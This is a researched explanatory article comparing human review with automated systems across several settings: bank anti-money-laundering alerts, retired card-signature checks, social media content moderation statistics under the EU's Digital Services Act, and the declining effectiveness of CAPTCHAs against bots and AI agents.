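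A survey of banks suggests that the figure is about right, but that it measures how many alerts analysts dismiss rather than how many are false. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. Its report *Getting to Effectiveness* says they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If each report came from a single alert, analysts dismissed 96% of alerts. Nobody checked whether the customers behind the dismissed alerts were innocent, so an alert that an analyst wrongly dismissed would also count as a false positive.

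The survey also found that police or other investigators followed up a median of 4% of reports, among the banks that kept such records. If that rate held for all 19 banks, there would be one follow-up per 625 alerts, though the banks that kept records may not be typical. The figures are old and come from an industry that pays for the work and wants less of it. To comply with the Act, the 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion. They also screened payments and customers against US sanctions lists, with a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. This screening may well deter people, since someone on a sanctions list has good reason not to open an account in their own name.

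Defenders of the system reply that a report nobody follows up at once can still help later, because investigators search the whole database when they open a case. Official figures give this some support. The ABA Banking Journal reports that over 87% of the cases IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related Bank Secrecy Act filing. At the FBI, 16% to 40% of investigations in fiscal 2024 were linked to such filings, depending on the crime. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that IRS investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025.

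These figures show that investigators use the database, but they are weak evidence about the analysts who review alerts. A search may find nothing, and most filings involve no suspicion, because banks also have to report cash deposits above $10,000. In fiscal 2024 financial institutions filed 20.5 million of these cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, so about four in five filings didn't require anyone to judge whether the customer was suspicious. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that objects to the searches on privacy grounds, makes a similar complaint about a FinCEN report that advertised "Effectiveness +90%". The figure was the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data.

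The number of reports keeps growing. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the total for calendar 2025 at 4.1 million, up 8% from 2024. The 4.7 million for fiscal 2024 comes from a different count, so the lower 2025 figure doesn't indicate a decline.

Banks know even less about their reviewers' accuracy than merchants, who at least hear about the frauds they approved. A bank that files a report typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association, and a dismissed alert may never come up again. Regulators have therefore judged the work by its paperwork. In the *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in January 2018, a representative of the large banks complained that bank examiners look at policies, procedures and the number of alerts and reports because they do not know what the reports achieved. Bloomberg Law's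 *Making SARs More Effective* likewise describes a quality standard based on clear writing and complete information.

The bank pays for all this. In a 2024 Bank Policy Institute survey, each report took an average of 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. When a bank misses a crime, the victims bear most of the harm, but regulators can fine the bank heavily if they discover serious failings. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for willful violations of the Act. Twenty-one hours of staff time costs far less than such a fine, so a bank has good reason to file whenever it is in doubt.

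AI agents could make reports even cheaper to produce. An expert Thomson Reuters interviewed expects them to produce more reports, but not necessarily better ones. People will presumably have to check what the agents write. When Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals about the greatest human risk to AI safety at their banks, the most common answer, chosen by 34%, was automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. The survey did not measure how many errors people miss.

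In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that banks' programs should aim at effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance", and that regulators should take certain actions against a properly established program only for the most serious deficiencies. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect everything, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The changes would probably take effect 12 months after a final rule. The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July. Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October, so a bank that stops reviewing its least useful alerts now takes a risk under the current rules.

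### Card signatures

For decades, cashiers were supposed to compare the signature on a card receipt with the one on the back of the card. According to *Credit Card Signatures Are Going Away Because They Were Useless* (Reisinger, 2018), the signature confirmed that the customer agreed to the purchase and the amount, and was also an attempt to verify the customer's identity.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how many impostors cashiers caught, so the case against the signature check is indirect. Mastercard's *Signing Off* cites a US survey in which only 40% of people said they had signed their cards. For the other 60%, the cashier had no signature to compare, and a thief could sign the card before using it. A counterfeiter could also sign a forged card. Even a handwriting expert would have caught almost none of these people. Thieves had to imitate a signature only when the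 stolen card was already signed, and the proportion of them that cashiers caught is unknown.

Mastercard announced in October 2017 that it would drop the signature requirement in the United States and Canada, and the other three large American networks followed. According to *Signing Off*, in the trade magazine Digital Transactions, the signature's value for authentication had "long passed". The changes took effect in April 2018. By then, much of the protection against fraud came from chips, which make cards hard to counterfeit. The Mercury News' *Visa joins other major credit cards in getting rid of signature requirement* (2018) reports that fraud fell by 66% in two years at businesses that accepted chip cards. The fall shows that another safeguard had become stronger, but it doesn't show that cashiers had been catching nothing before. A chip also doesn't prove who is holding the card, which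 is why Canada, Australia and most of Europe had replaced the signature with a chip and a PIN.

Checking signatures took cashiers' time and required shops to store receipts. Shops kept doing it because the card networks' contracts required signatures and used them as evidence when a customer disputed a charge. From 2015, the contracts also made merchants without chip readers liable for fraud, as Fortune (2018) recounts, so a merchant could protect itself better by buying a reader than by training its cashiers to study handwriting. The networks stopped using signatures as evidence in disputes on April 13, 2018, according to *Worldpay Update*, a payment company's notice to merchants. Walmart had already stopped collecting signatures, and Target planned to stop that month.

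Visa kept the signature requirement for cards without a chip and for terminals that could not read one. A second check would have been most useful for these payments, but a counterfeiter could sign the fake card himself. A merchant without a chip reader was still liable if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card, even if the merchant had compared the signatures carefully.

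## What do human moderators add to automated content moderation?

Software on the largest social media platforms removes most rule-breaking posts without human involvement. Human moderators decide many of the doubtful cases, answer reports from users and supply the decisions the software learns from. Like fraud analysts, they catch bad items the software would have let through and approve good ones it would have blocked. Both effects showed up in 2020, when Facebook and YouTube suddenly had far fewer people to review posts. More recent tests suggest that software has caught up with moderators on short English posts, but they provide much less evidence about other material.

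### From upload to appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report on their moderation every six months. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical process. Software limits how fast an account can post, which stops many bots. It compares new posts with a library of material already found to break the rules, and usually removes close copies. AI models then estimate how likely a post is to violate a rule. Depending on the result, the software removes the post, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a moderator. It ranks the moderators' queue by how severe a violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Users can also report posts, and people can appeal Facebook's decision to remove a post or leave it up.

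Moderators affect many posts they never see. When a moderator bans an image, matching software can remove thousands of copies. Their decisions also become training data for the AI models. Before Meta fully launches a new tool, it records what the tool would have done and has people check the results.

The next table covers posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. The last column is approximate because some restored posts came from appeals filed in an earlier period.

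| Rule broken | Posts removed | Removed by software | Restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 46 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% | 27 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17 |
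| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16 |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 35 |

People made 19% of the removals, or 34% if we leave out spam. They made most of the removals for bullying and threats, where the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. Appeals succeeded least often under the rules that people mostly enforced, which might mean that moderators make fewer mistakes than software. But users choose which removals to appeal, and someone whose holiday photo was removed for nudity may have a clearer case than someone who insulted a neighbor.

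Counting removals also understates what moderators do, because it omits the posts they decide to leave up. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today, a trade publication. It had 3,738 moderators for the region. The other 6.1 million removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably review far more than 13 items a day, so that count must omit most of their decisions.

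### What the error rates leave out

The first DSA reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked eight platforms' reports against the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate, to the nearest percent, but caught only 52% of violations. Both figures can be true because almost all posts are harmless, and software that passes them is nearly always right. If the 52% is correct, the software missed almost half of the violations, and only users or moderators could have caught those. TikTok reported a figure of 94% and YouTube one of 0.15%. YouTube's figure for ads was over 99.9%, so its figure for ordinary videos probably measured something different.

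The reports and the database often differ on how much of the moderation people do. X marked nearly all its decisions in the database as non-automated, even though it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, while the database has 169 million. Trujillo and colleagues found such gaps on most of the platforms, so the human share of decisions is uncertain even where a company publishes a precise figure.

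Reversals reveal some mistaken removals. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and won 30% of those appeals, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta later reversed 4.1% of its automated actions. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The rates may differ because the software works worse in some languages or because users appeal more readily in some countries. Meta treats the rate as only a rough guide, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error.

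Far fewer figures exist for violations that stay up. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported Facebook posts objected 1.9 million times to decisions to leave them up. Facebook reviewed the posts again and removed about 190,000, or one in ten.

### Spring 2020

In March 2020, Facebook sent its moderators home because of COVID-19 and relied more on software. The figures below cover Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram. They come from two reports by Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*.

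| Posts acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
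| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Instagram's action on self-harm content fell by 79%, then recovered as review capacity partly returned. This is the best evidence in the table that moderators were finding content the software missed, although the software also improved over the summer. Facebook's self-harm figure is weaker evidence. It fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 when the moderators left, but it had already dropped from 5 million the quarter before, when most of them were still working. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists a later revision to its self-harm figures.

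The drop in removals doesn't show how many individual violations moderators had been catching. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explained that automation extends one reviewer's decision to many more posts. If each decision hypothetically led to 20 removals, Instagram's missing million removals would represent about 50,000 missing decisions. The drop also doesn't prove that people were especially good at recognizing self-harm. Rosen said that moderators could hardly review graphic material at home with their families around them, so the company had lost more human review there than elsewhere. Child-safety figures moved in opposite directions on the two platforms, so they don't support a conclusion about the whole category.

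Hate speech removals rose at about the same time as the company expanded its detection software in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian, English and Burmese, so the rise doesn't show that moderators had added nothing. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of the extra removals were correct, because it had almost stopped handling appeals. That quarter, it removed 8.7 million posts under its terrorism rules, and it restored 533,000 posts it had removed under the same rules, all without an appeal.

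YouTube's experience is easier to interpret because the company kept its appeals open and explained its choice. According to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, YouTube chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check.

| YouTube in 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
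| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

The number of removals comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the figures for extremism and appeals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. I calculated the first-quarter reinstatements from the success rate. Child safety accounted for 3.8 million of the second quarter's removals, spam for 3.2 million and nudity for 1.7 million, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

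Successful appeals rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of YouTube's removals between the two quarters. The true error rate was probably higher in both, because people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason to appeal in the second quarter, because YouTube generally stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed. YouTube's moderators normally clear millions of videos flagged by software each quarter. Their main contribution was therefore to prevent wrongful removals, which a count of violations caught would not measure.

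### Can newer models replace that judgment?

The software of 2020 is a poor guide to what today's language models can do. Comparing the models with people is also hard because moderators disagree about what breaks a rule.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and three that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Two of the researchers used Bluesky's definition of rudeness to judge 520 posts that Bluesky had labeled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Any two of the human judges (the two researchers and Bluesky's moderation service) agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91%. On this task, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about as often as the human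 judges agreed with each other.

On posts where all the humans agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. They hardly ever wrongly flagged posts as intolerant or threatening, but they missed more of these posts than of the rude ones. The test used only English text, without pictures, links or replies, so it left out much of the context a moderator might need.

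Disputed labels limit how high any hit rate can go. *ModerationBench*, a test set described in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), also draws on Bluesky. The researchers labeled each post themselves and agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged only 83.7% unsafe. A reviewer who shared their judgment exactly would therefore have a hit rate of 83.7% when tested against Bluesky's labels. The other 16.3% would count as misses, although the researchers would say that Bluesky was wrong about those posts.

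The researchers judged 34.6% of "near-moderated" posts unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Bluesky had not labeled the near-moderated posts. It uses both people and software to moderate, so neither had stopped the unsafe ones.

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared professional reviewers with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,500 videos that some advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers scored higher in every category. However, the researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, and professional reviewers also supplied the answers counted as correct, which gave the human side an advantage. The models are now several generations old.

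A platform could instead send people only the posts on which the models disagree. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested this on hate speech detection with 171 Korean samples. Three AI moderators all agreed on 143 samples, and the other 28 went to three graduate students from Indonesia and Germany, which cut the human workload by 84%. The students were right on 75% of those 28, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, or about nine more correct decisions.

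The students reviewed only the posts on which the AI moderators disagreed. The students got about seven of these wrong, while the AI moderators were wrong on 31 of the 143 posts on which they agreed. About four in five of the remaining errors were therefore in posts that no person saw. Better models would make fewer such errors, but people can't catch the mistakes that models share if they review only the posts on which the models disagree.

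These three comparisons support using models for the first decision on short, public text. They don't show whether moderators still catch much in private disputes, new slang or long videos, especially outside English. None of them focused on self-harm or child abuse, where Facebook said in 2020 that it relied heavily on people.

### Quotas and answer keys

How a platform manages its moderators affects which violations they look for. A time limit on each item steers them toward violations they can see at a glance. Levi and colleagues had reviewers watch up to a minute of each video. In 89% of the risky videos, the warning signs appeared in at least two of the text, pictures and sound, but in the rest they appeared in only one. A moderator allowed 20 seconds for a minute-long video would reasonably read the caption and skim the pictures, and would miss a threat spoken near the end. Software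 that has already analyzed the caption and pictures may well have caught what the moderator has time to see.

Platforms also grade moderators. Meta, for example, audits random samples of their decisions to check whether they apply the rules as it expects. A grade that is simply the percentage of decisions matching a reference answer gives moderators a reason to flag less. Suppose that 2.7% of posts are bad, as among the random posts in *ModerationBench*, and that a moderator has a sensitivity (d′) of 2. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give these results.

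| What the moderator does | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Maximizes agreement | 21% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Treats a miss as 36 times as bad as a false alarm | 84% | 16% | 84.1% |

When moderators are graded on agreement, one who catches 84% of the bad posts scores much worse than one who never looks at the posts. The problem is smaller when software has already filtered the queue. If 34.6% of the posts were bad, a moderator who maximized agreement would catch about 75% of them. Grading moderators separately on the bad posts they catch and the good posts they wrongly flag would avoid most of the distortion.

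Separate grades would not help if the labels used for grading are wrong. If Bluesky graded moderators against its existing labels, they would lose marks for every unsafe post they flagged that the labels had missed. Moderators graded this way have good reason to learn to predict the label, and to avoid flagging a new kind of abuse until the labels include it. Abuse that only moderators catch would then go unreported, even if they could still recognize it.

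### Fewer moderators

TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by 41% since October 2024, when it had 6,354 moderators, though it added 64 in the first half of 2026. The company points to the accuracy of its software, reporting that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. At that rate, about 2.3 million of the 98 million automated removals in the following half-year would have been wrong. The figure also covers only posts the software acted on, so it can't show whether the cuts left more violations up.

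Meta also presents its newer AI as a way to make enforcement more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* links a fall in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems" and says that less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram was wrongly removed. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean more than 100 million mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company has begun using more advanced AI for enforcement, and that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives late in 2025.

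Independent reviewers have also found many posts wrongly left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers users' challenges to platforms' decisions, which the body is certified to hear under the DSA. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left reported hate speech up, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. People challenge only the decisions they object to, so the error rate across all such decisions is surely lower. The errors don't necessarily come from software. Meta says that people review every notice of illegal content filed under the DSA, apart from duplicates, which get the original human decision. Some moderators may be leaving up posts that the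 appeals body would remove, and employing more moderators under the same rules might change little.

Moderators also label samples of what users see, which helps platforms estimate how many violations they have missed. Late in 2025, Meta's estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which had changed how people labeled the samples. Meta now plans to use AI for these estimates too. Unless people keep checking some of the samples independently, a violation that the AI fails to recognize could stay up and also be left out of the estimate.

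## Why do websites still use CAPTCHAs that software can solve?

Fraud analysts and content moderators examine what other people send, whereas a CAPTCHA uses software to test the person. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. A typical CAPTCHA asks visitors to type distorted letters or pick out pictures of buses before they open an account or buy a ticket. It is meant to block bots, programs that create fake accounts, post spam or buy up tickets. Bots are therefore the bad items the test should catch, and a person it stops is a false alarm.

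Like a human review, a CAPTCHA takes up people's time and can become less effective. It declines because bots improve, not because it gets tired or careless as a human reviewer can.

### From distorted text to background scores

According to *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), the computer scientists who proposed the CAPTCHA in 2003 expected it either to give websites a working test or, if programs could read the distorted text, to show that AI had advanced. The reCAPTCHA service, which appeared in 2007 and which Google bought in 2009, also used people's answers as labels for training software. By 2014, programs could read the distorted text with over 99% accuracy.

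Google began switching to pictures in 2012. In 2014 it launched reCAPTCHA v2, which shows a box marked "I'm not a robot". When a visitor clicks the box, Google's software weighs signals such as cookies and browsing history. Visitors who seem low-risk go straight through, and the rest have to complete a task such as finding the fire hydrants in a grid of pictures. Version 3, launched in 2018, scores visitors in the background and lets the website decide how to handle low scores. Researchers beat each of these tests within a few years.

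| Test | In Google's service from | Published solving rates |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 2009 | 99.8% by 2014 |
| Clicking a box | 2014 | 100% in 2016 |
| Picture grid | 2014 | 71% in 2016, 85% in 2020 |
| Background score | 2018 | 97% in 2019 |

Researchers measured these rates under conditions they chose, and Google has changed its tests since. The rates show that a capable attacker could get through, but not what share of everyday bots did.

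### People and programs compared

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared how 1,400 people did on 14,000 CAPTCHAs, of the kinds popular websites use, with the best published results for bots. The comparison includes hCaptcha, a competitor of Google's reCAPTCHA.

| Test | People's time | People correct | Bots' time | Bots correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
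| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The 50–84% figure for text measures how often people agreed with one another, and much of the shortfall comes from disagreement over capital letters. The picture puzzles give better evidence. If a failed puzzle counts as a flag, reCAPTCHA's pictures stopped 15% of bots and 19% of people, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.2. For hCaptcha it was between −1.2 and −1.5. A negative sensitivity means that people failed more often than bots, so a website would do better to admit only the visitors who fail. The comparison is rough because the bot figures come from earlier papers that used different puzzles.

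Searles, Prapty and Tsudik ran reCAPTCHA v2 for about 13 months on the account pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, where 3,625 people used it without knowing about the study. Assuming that the slowest fifth of the tests included pictures, they estimated that clicking the box took an average of 1.85 seconds and picture tests took 10.3 seconds. People answered 93% of the picture tests correctly.

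Users had to log in to the university's network before they reached the test, so nearly all of them must have been human. Google's background check still sent 1,909 of 9,538 sessions, or 20%, to the pictures, and 19 sessions failed. A manager who saw only those failures on Google's dashboard might have concluded that the test had blocked 19 bots.

A year later, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) described a program whose final version passed every test. The program needed an average of 2.71 picture puzzles per test and a human needed 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The researchers apparently compared the program with only one person, on Google's demonstration page, and the two received different mixes of puzzles. The result shows that a program could pass reliably, but it is weak evidence of how the program compares with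 people in general.

Results for AI agents since then vary widely. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its reCAPTCHA v2 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 56% and GPT-5, which often ran out of time, passed 28%. Roundtable ran only 75 trials in all and is building a rival way to verify people. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested later models on ten kinds of laboratory-built puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so current rates are probably higher.

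Programs built for CAPTCHAs do better on the familiar puzzles. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), a small model trained for the task solved 96% of picture grids, compared with 88% for people, but only 32% of one kind of distorted text, compared with 92% for people. In *Robot Visions* (2026), Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. Their models solved only about half of the individual puzzles, but a visitor who fails one usually gets another. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, 94% of visitors would pass within four attempts.

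A website has to worry about whichever solver an attacker chooses, so the 92.6% matters more than GPT-5's 28%.

Designers keep looking for puzzles that only people can solve. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested 20 newer types of CAPTCHA, on which people averaged 93.3% and every AI agent scored far lower. *GestaltBench* (2026) covered several kinds of hidden-picture puzzle. On one kind, people scored 69% and the best AI model scored 47%, but on another, people scored 71% and the best model scored 88%. Even on the first kind, 31% of people failed and the sensitivity for detecting bots was only about 0.55, so a website using it would turn away many customers and still admit nearly half the bots.

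### Is there any security left?

A CAPTCHA that every bot can pass may still make an attack more expensive, slow it down, or give other software a chance to spot the bot. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 offers "no real security" and that websites should abandon it, but their argument relies mostly on how well bots can solve the test.

A CAPTCHA was only ever a cost to attackers, even when no program could solve it. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", where attackers pay people to solve the puzzles. For an attacker who uses software, the average cost of getting through once is

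cost per pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attack is worth making only if each solved CAPTCHA brings in more money than it costs to solve. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 solver by Teoh and colleagues that cost 2.4 cents per attempt and succeeded 60.7% of the time, so each solved CAPTCHA cost about four cents. That would deter a spammer who earns a cent per message, but would hardly deter someone reselling concert tickets.

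This defense gets weaker as solving gets cheaper. The models Sivakorn and Gottlieb used cost nothing per attempt beyond running a laptop. A person still spends about ten seconds on a picture test, which is worth two cents at roughly the US minimum wage, so the puzzle itself may now cost people more than it costs bot operators.

There is better evidence that CAPTCHAs slow attacks. Plesner and colleagues ran their program repeatedly from one connection, and after about 20 runs Google's software began serving many more puzzles. The program got stuck, and the researchers ended that trial after about 200 puzzles. They later found a way around the limit, but a less determined attacker might have given up.

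A puzzle also lets a site check how a visitor behaves while solving it. Song and colleagues ran a version of their benchmark in which the agent's clicks and movements had to be consistent with actually solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best agent scored 45%. The benchmark didn't compare agents with people, so these rules might reject many people too. Google's background checks were much less effective against Sivakorn and Gottlieb, who passed 92.6% of their sessions with browsers that had no history.

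The company hCaptcha (2026) argues that its CAPTCHAs raise attackers' costs, slow them down and help to detect them. It reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% after websites adopt its service for large businesses. But hCaptcha sells the service, and it compares only traffic before and after adoption. Websites often buy protection during an attack, which might have died down anyway. The service also includes invisible checks, and hCaptcha says that most visitors never see a puzzle, so the puzzles may account for only a small part of the drop. A website could measure their effect by removing the puzzle for a random sample of suspicious visitors, keeping the invisible checks, and comparing how much abuse followed with and without it.

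Picture puzzles probably still stop cheap or careless attacks, so it is too strong to say that they provide "no security". But there is only weak evidence that they stop anyone with a good solver.

### Who pays and who gains

Picture tests also help people whom the background check wrongly flags as suspicious. Plesner and colleagues point out that a website relying on the check's score alone could lock out people with little browsing history. At Irvine, 1,890 of the 1,909 sessions (99%) that Google's software sent to the picture test ended in success. The test let these people in, much as fraud analysts approve orders that software would have declined. But in a different study, bots passed 93% of the time, so the picture test would also let in most of the bots that the background check had flagged. These results help explain why Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the picture test the weakest link.

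Visitors do most of the work that CAPTCHAs require, and almost none of their time appears in a website's budget. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour. The old text version accounts for 497 million of those hours and v2 for 322 million. Both figures assume 100 million tests a day, based on a company page from 2010. The v2 estimate also uses the average solving time at Irvine, where the users were mostly young students on the easy setting. The true total could be much higher or lower.

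CAPTCHAs do lose websites customers. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that 174 of the 574 people who started one of their paid studies quit before the end. Participants who encountered CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. No group did the same tasks without CAPTCHAs, so the study can't show how many people the CAPTCHAs drove away. Website owners can't easily tell either, because visitors who leave rarely explain why.

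Convenience is another likely reason. Salman and Bicakci (2026) say in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* that websites still choose reCAPTCHA v2 partly because it is easy to install and gives them a visible test. They offer no survey to support this, but it is consistent with reCAPTCHA's market share. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues cite data in which 97.3% of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs used reCAPTCHA. Many owners therefore probably did not compare how often it catches bots with how often the alternatives do.

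Searles, Prapty and Tsudik suspect that Google keeps the service going for its by-products. They value the labels that people have produced at $8.75–32.3 billion per sale of the full set, based on what Google charged for labeling data. This estimate assumes that someone would buy about 250 billion labels at full price. But the 1,000 puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected contained only 13 kinds of object, and bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars made up over 76%. Few buyers need billions more labels for the same objects. The labels also lose value as the test weakens, because a program that can solve the puzzle can label the picture. They therefore better explain why Google wanted the picture test in 2014 than why it still uses it.

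The other by-product is tracking data. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that Google may have made $888 billion from cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a browser. They multiply 329 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions by $2.70, the average lifetime value of a cookie. This assumes that every session creates a new cookie, although one cookie can last through many sessions. If each lasted for 100, the total would be $8.9 billion. The original estimate also averages about $99 billion a year, while US spending on all third-party audience data was $22 billion in 2021, according to the same paper.

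Even the smaller amount would be a good reason to offer the service, but it would not explain why websites install it. Tracking may also matter less in future. Google announced in 2026 that it would become a "data processor" for reCAPTCHA, so each website decides how to use its visitors' personal data (InfoQ, 2026).

### QR codes instead of puzzles

On April 22, 2026, Google launched Fraud Defense, a wider service that includes reCAPTCHA. It is meant to recognize AI agents as well as people and ordinary bots, according to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*. A shop might want to admit an agent that is buying something for a customer, so the goal is no longer always to check that a visitor is human. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says that existing customers joined automatically and don't need to change anything. Google says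 it protects over 14 million domains.

When a visitor's behavior looks fraudulent, the website can ask that a person scan a QR code with a phone. Google openly presents this test as a cost to attackers. Zhen, a product manager at the company, says the code is "designed to make automated fraud economically unviable".

Passing now depends more on the phone than on the person's ability to solve anything. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, which is part of Google's software (Holwerda, 2026, *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*). This is a problem for people who have removed Google's software from their phones. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that companies will be able to block people who use independent versions of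 Android to protect their privacy. Developers of such systems have also complained, according to CyberInsider.

Kushnir (2026), writing for a competing CAPTCHA service, argues that the check proves only that Google approves of the device. He compares it to a device-checking plan that Google withdrew in 2023 after public objections. Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, from another competitor, warns that the check could help identify people across websites and notes that a camera pointed at a screen can scan the code without a person. Google Cloud advertises reCAPTCHA as protecting privacy by default, with measures such as anonymization.

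An attacker with a camera still needs an approved phone, so the cost of an attack depends on how often one phone can pass. If a phone costs $100 and can pass 100,000 tests before Google blocks it, each pass costs a tenth of a cent. If it can pass only 100, each costs a dollar. A strict limit on passes per phone would protect websites well, but the simplest way to enforce it is to recognize each phone when it returns, which is what worries the privacy critics.

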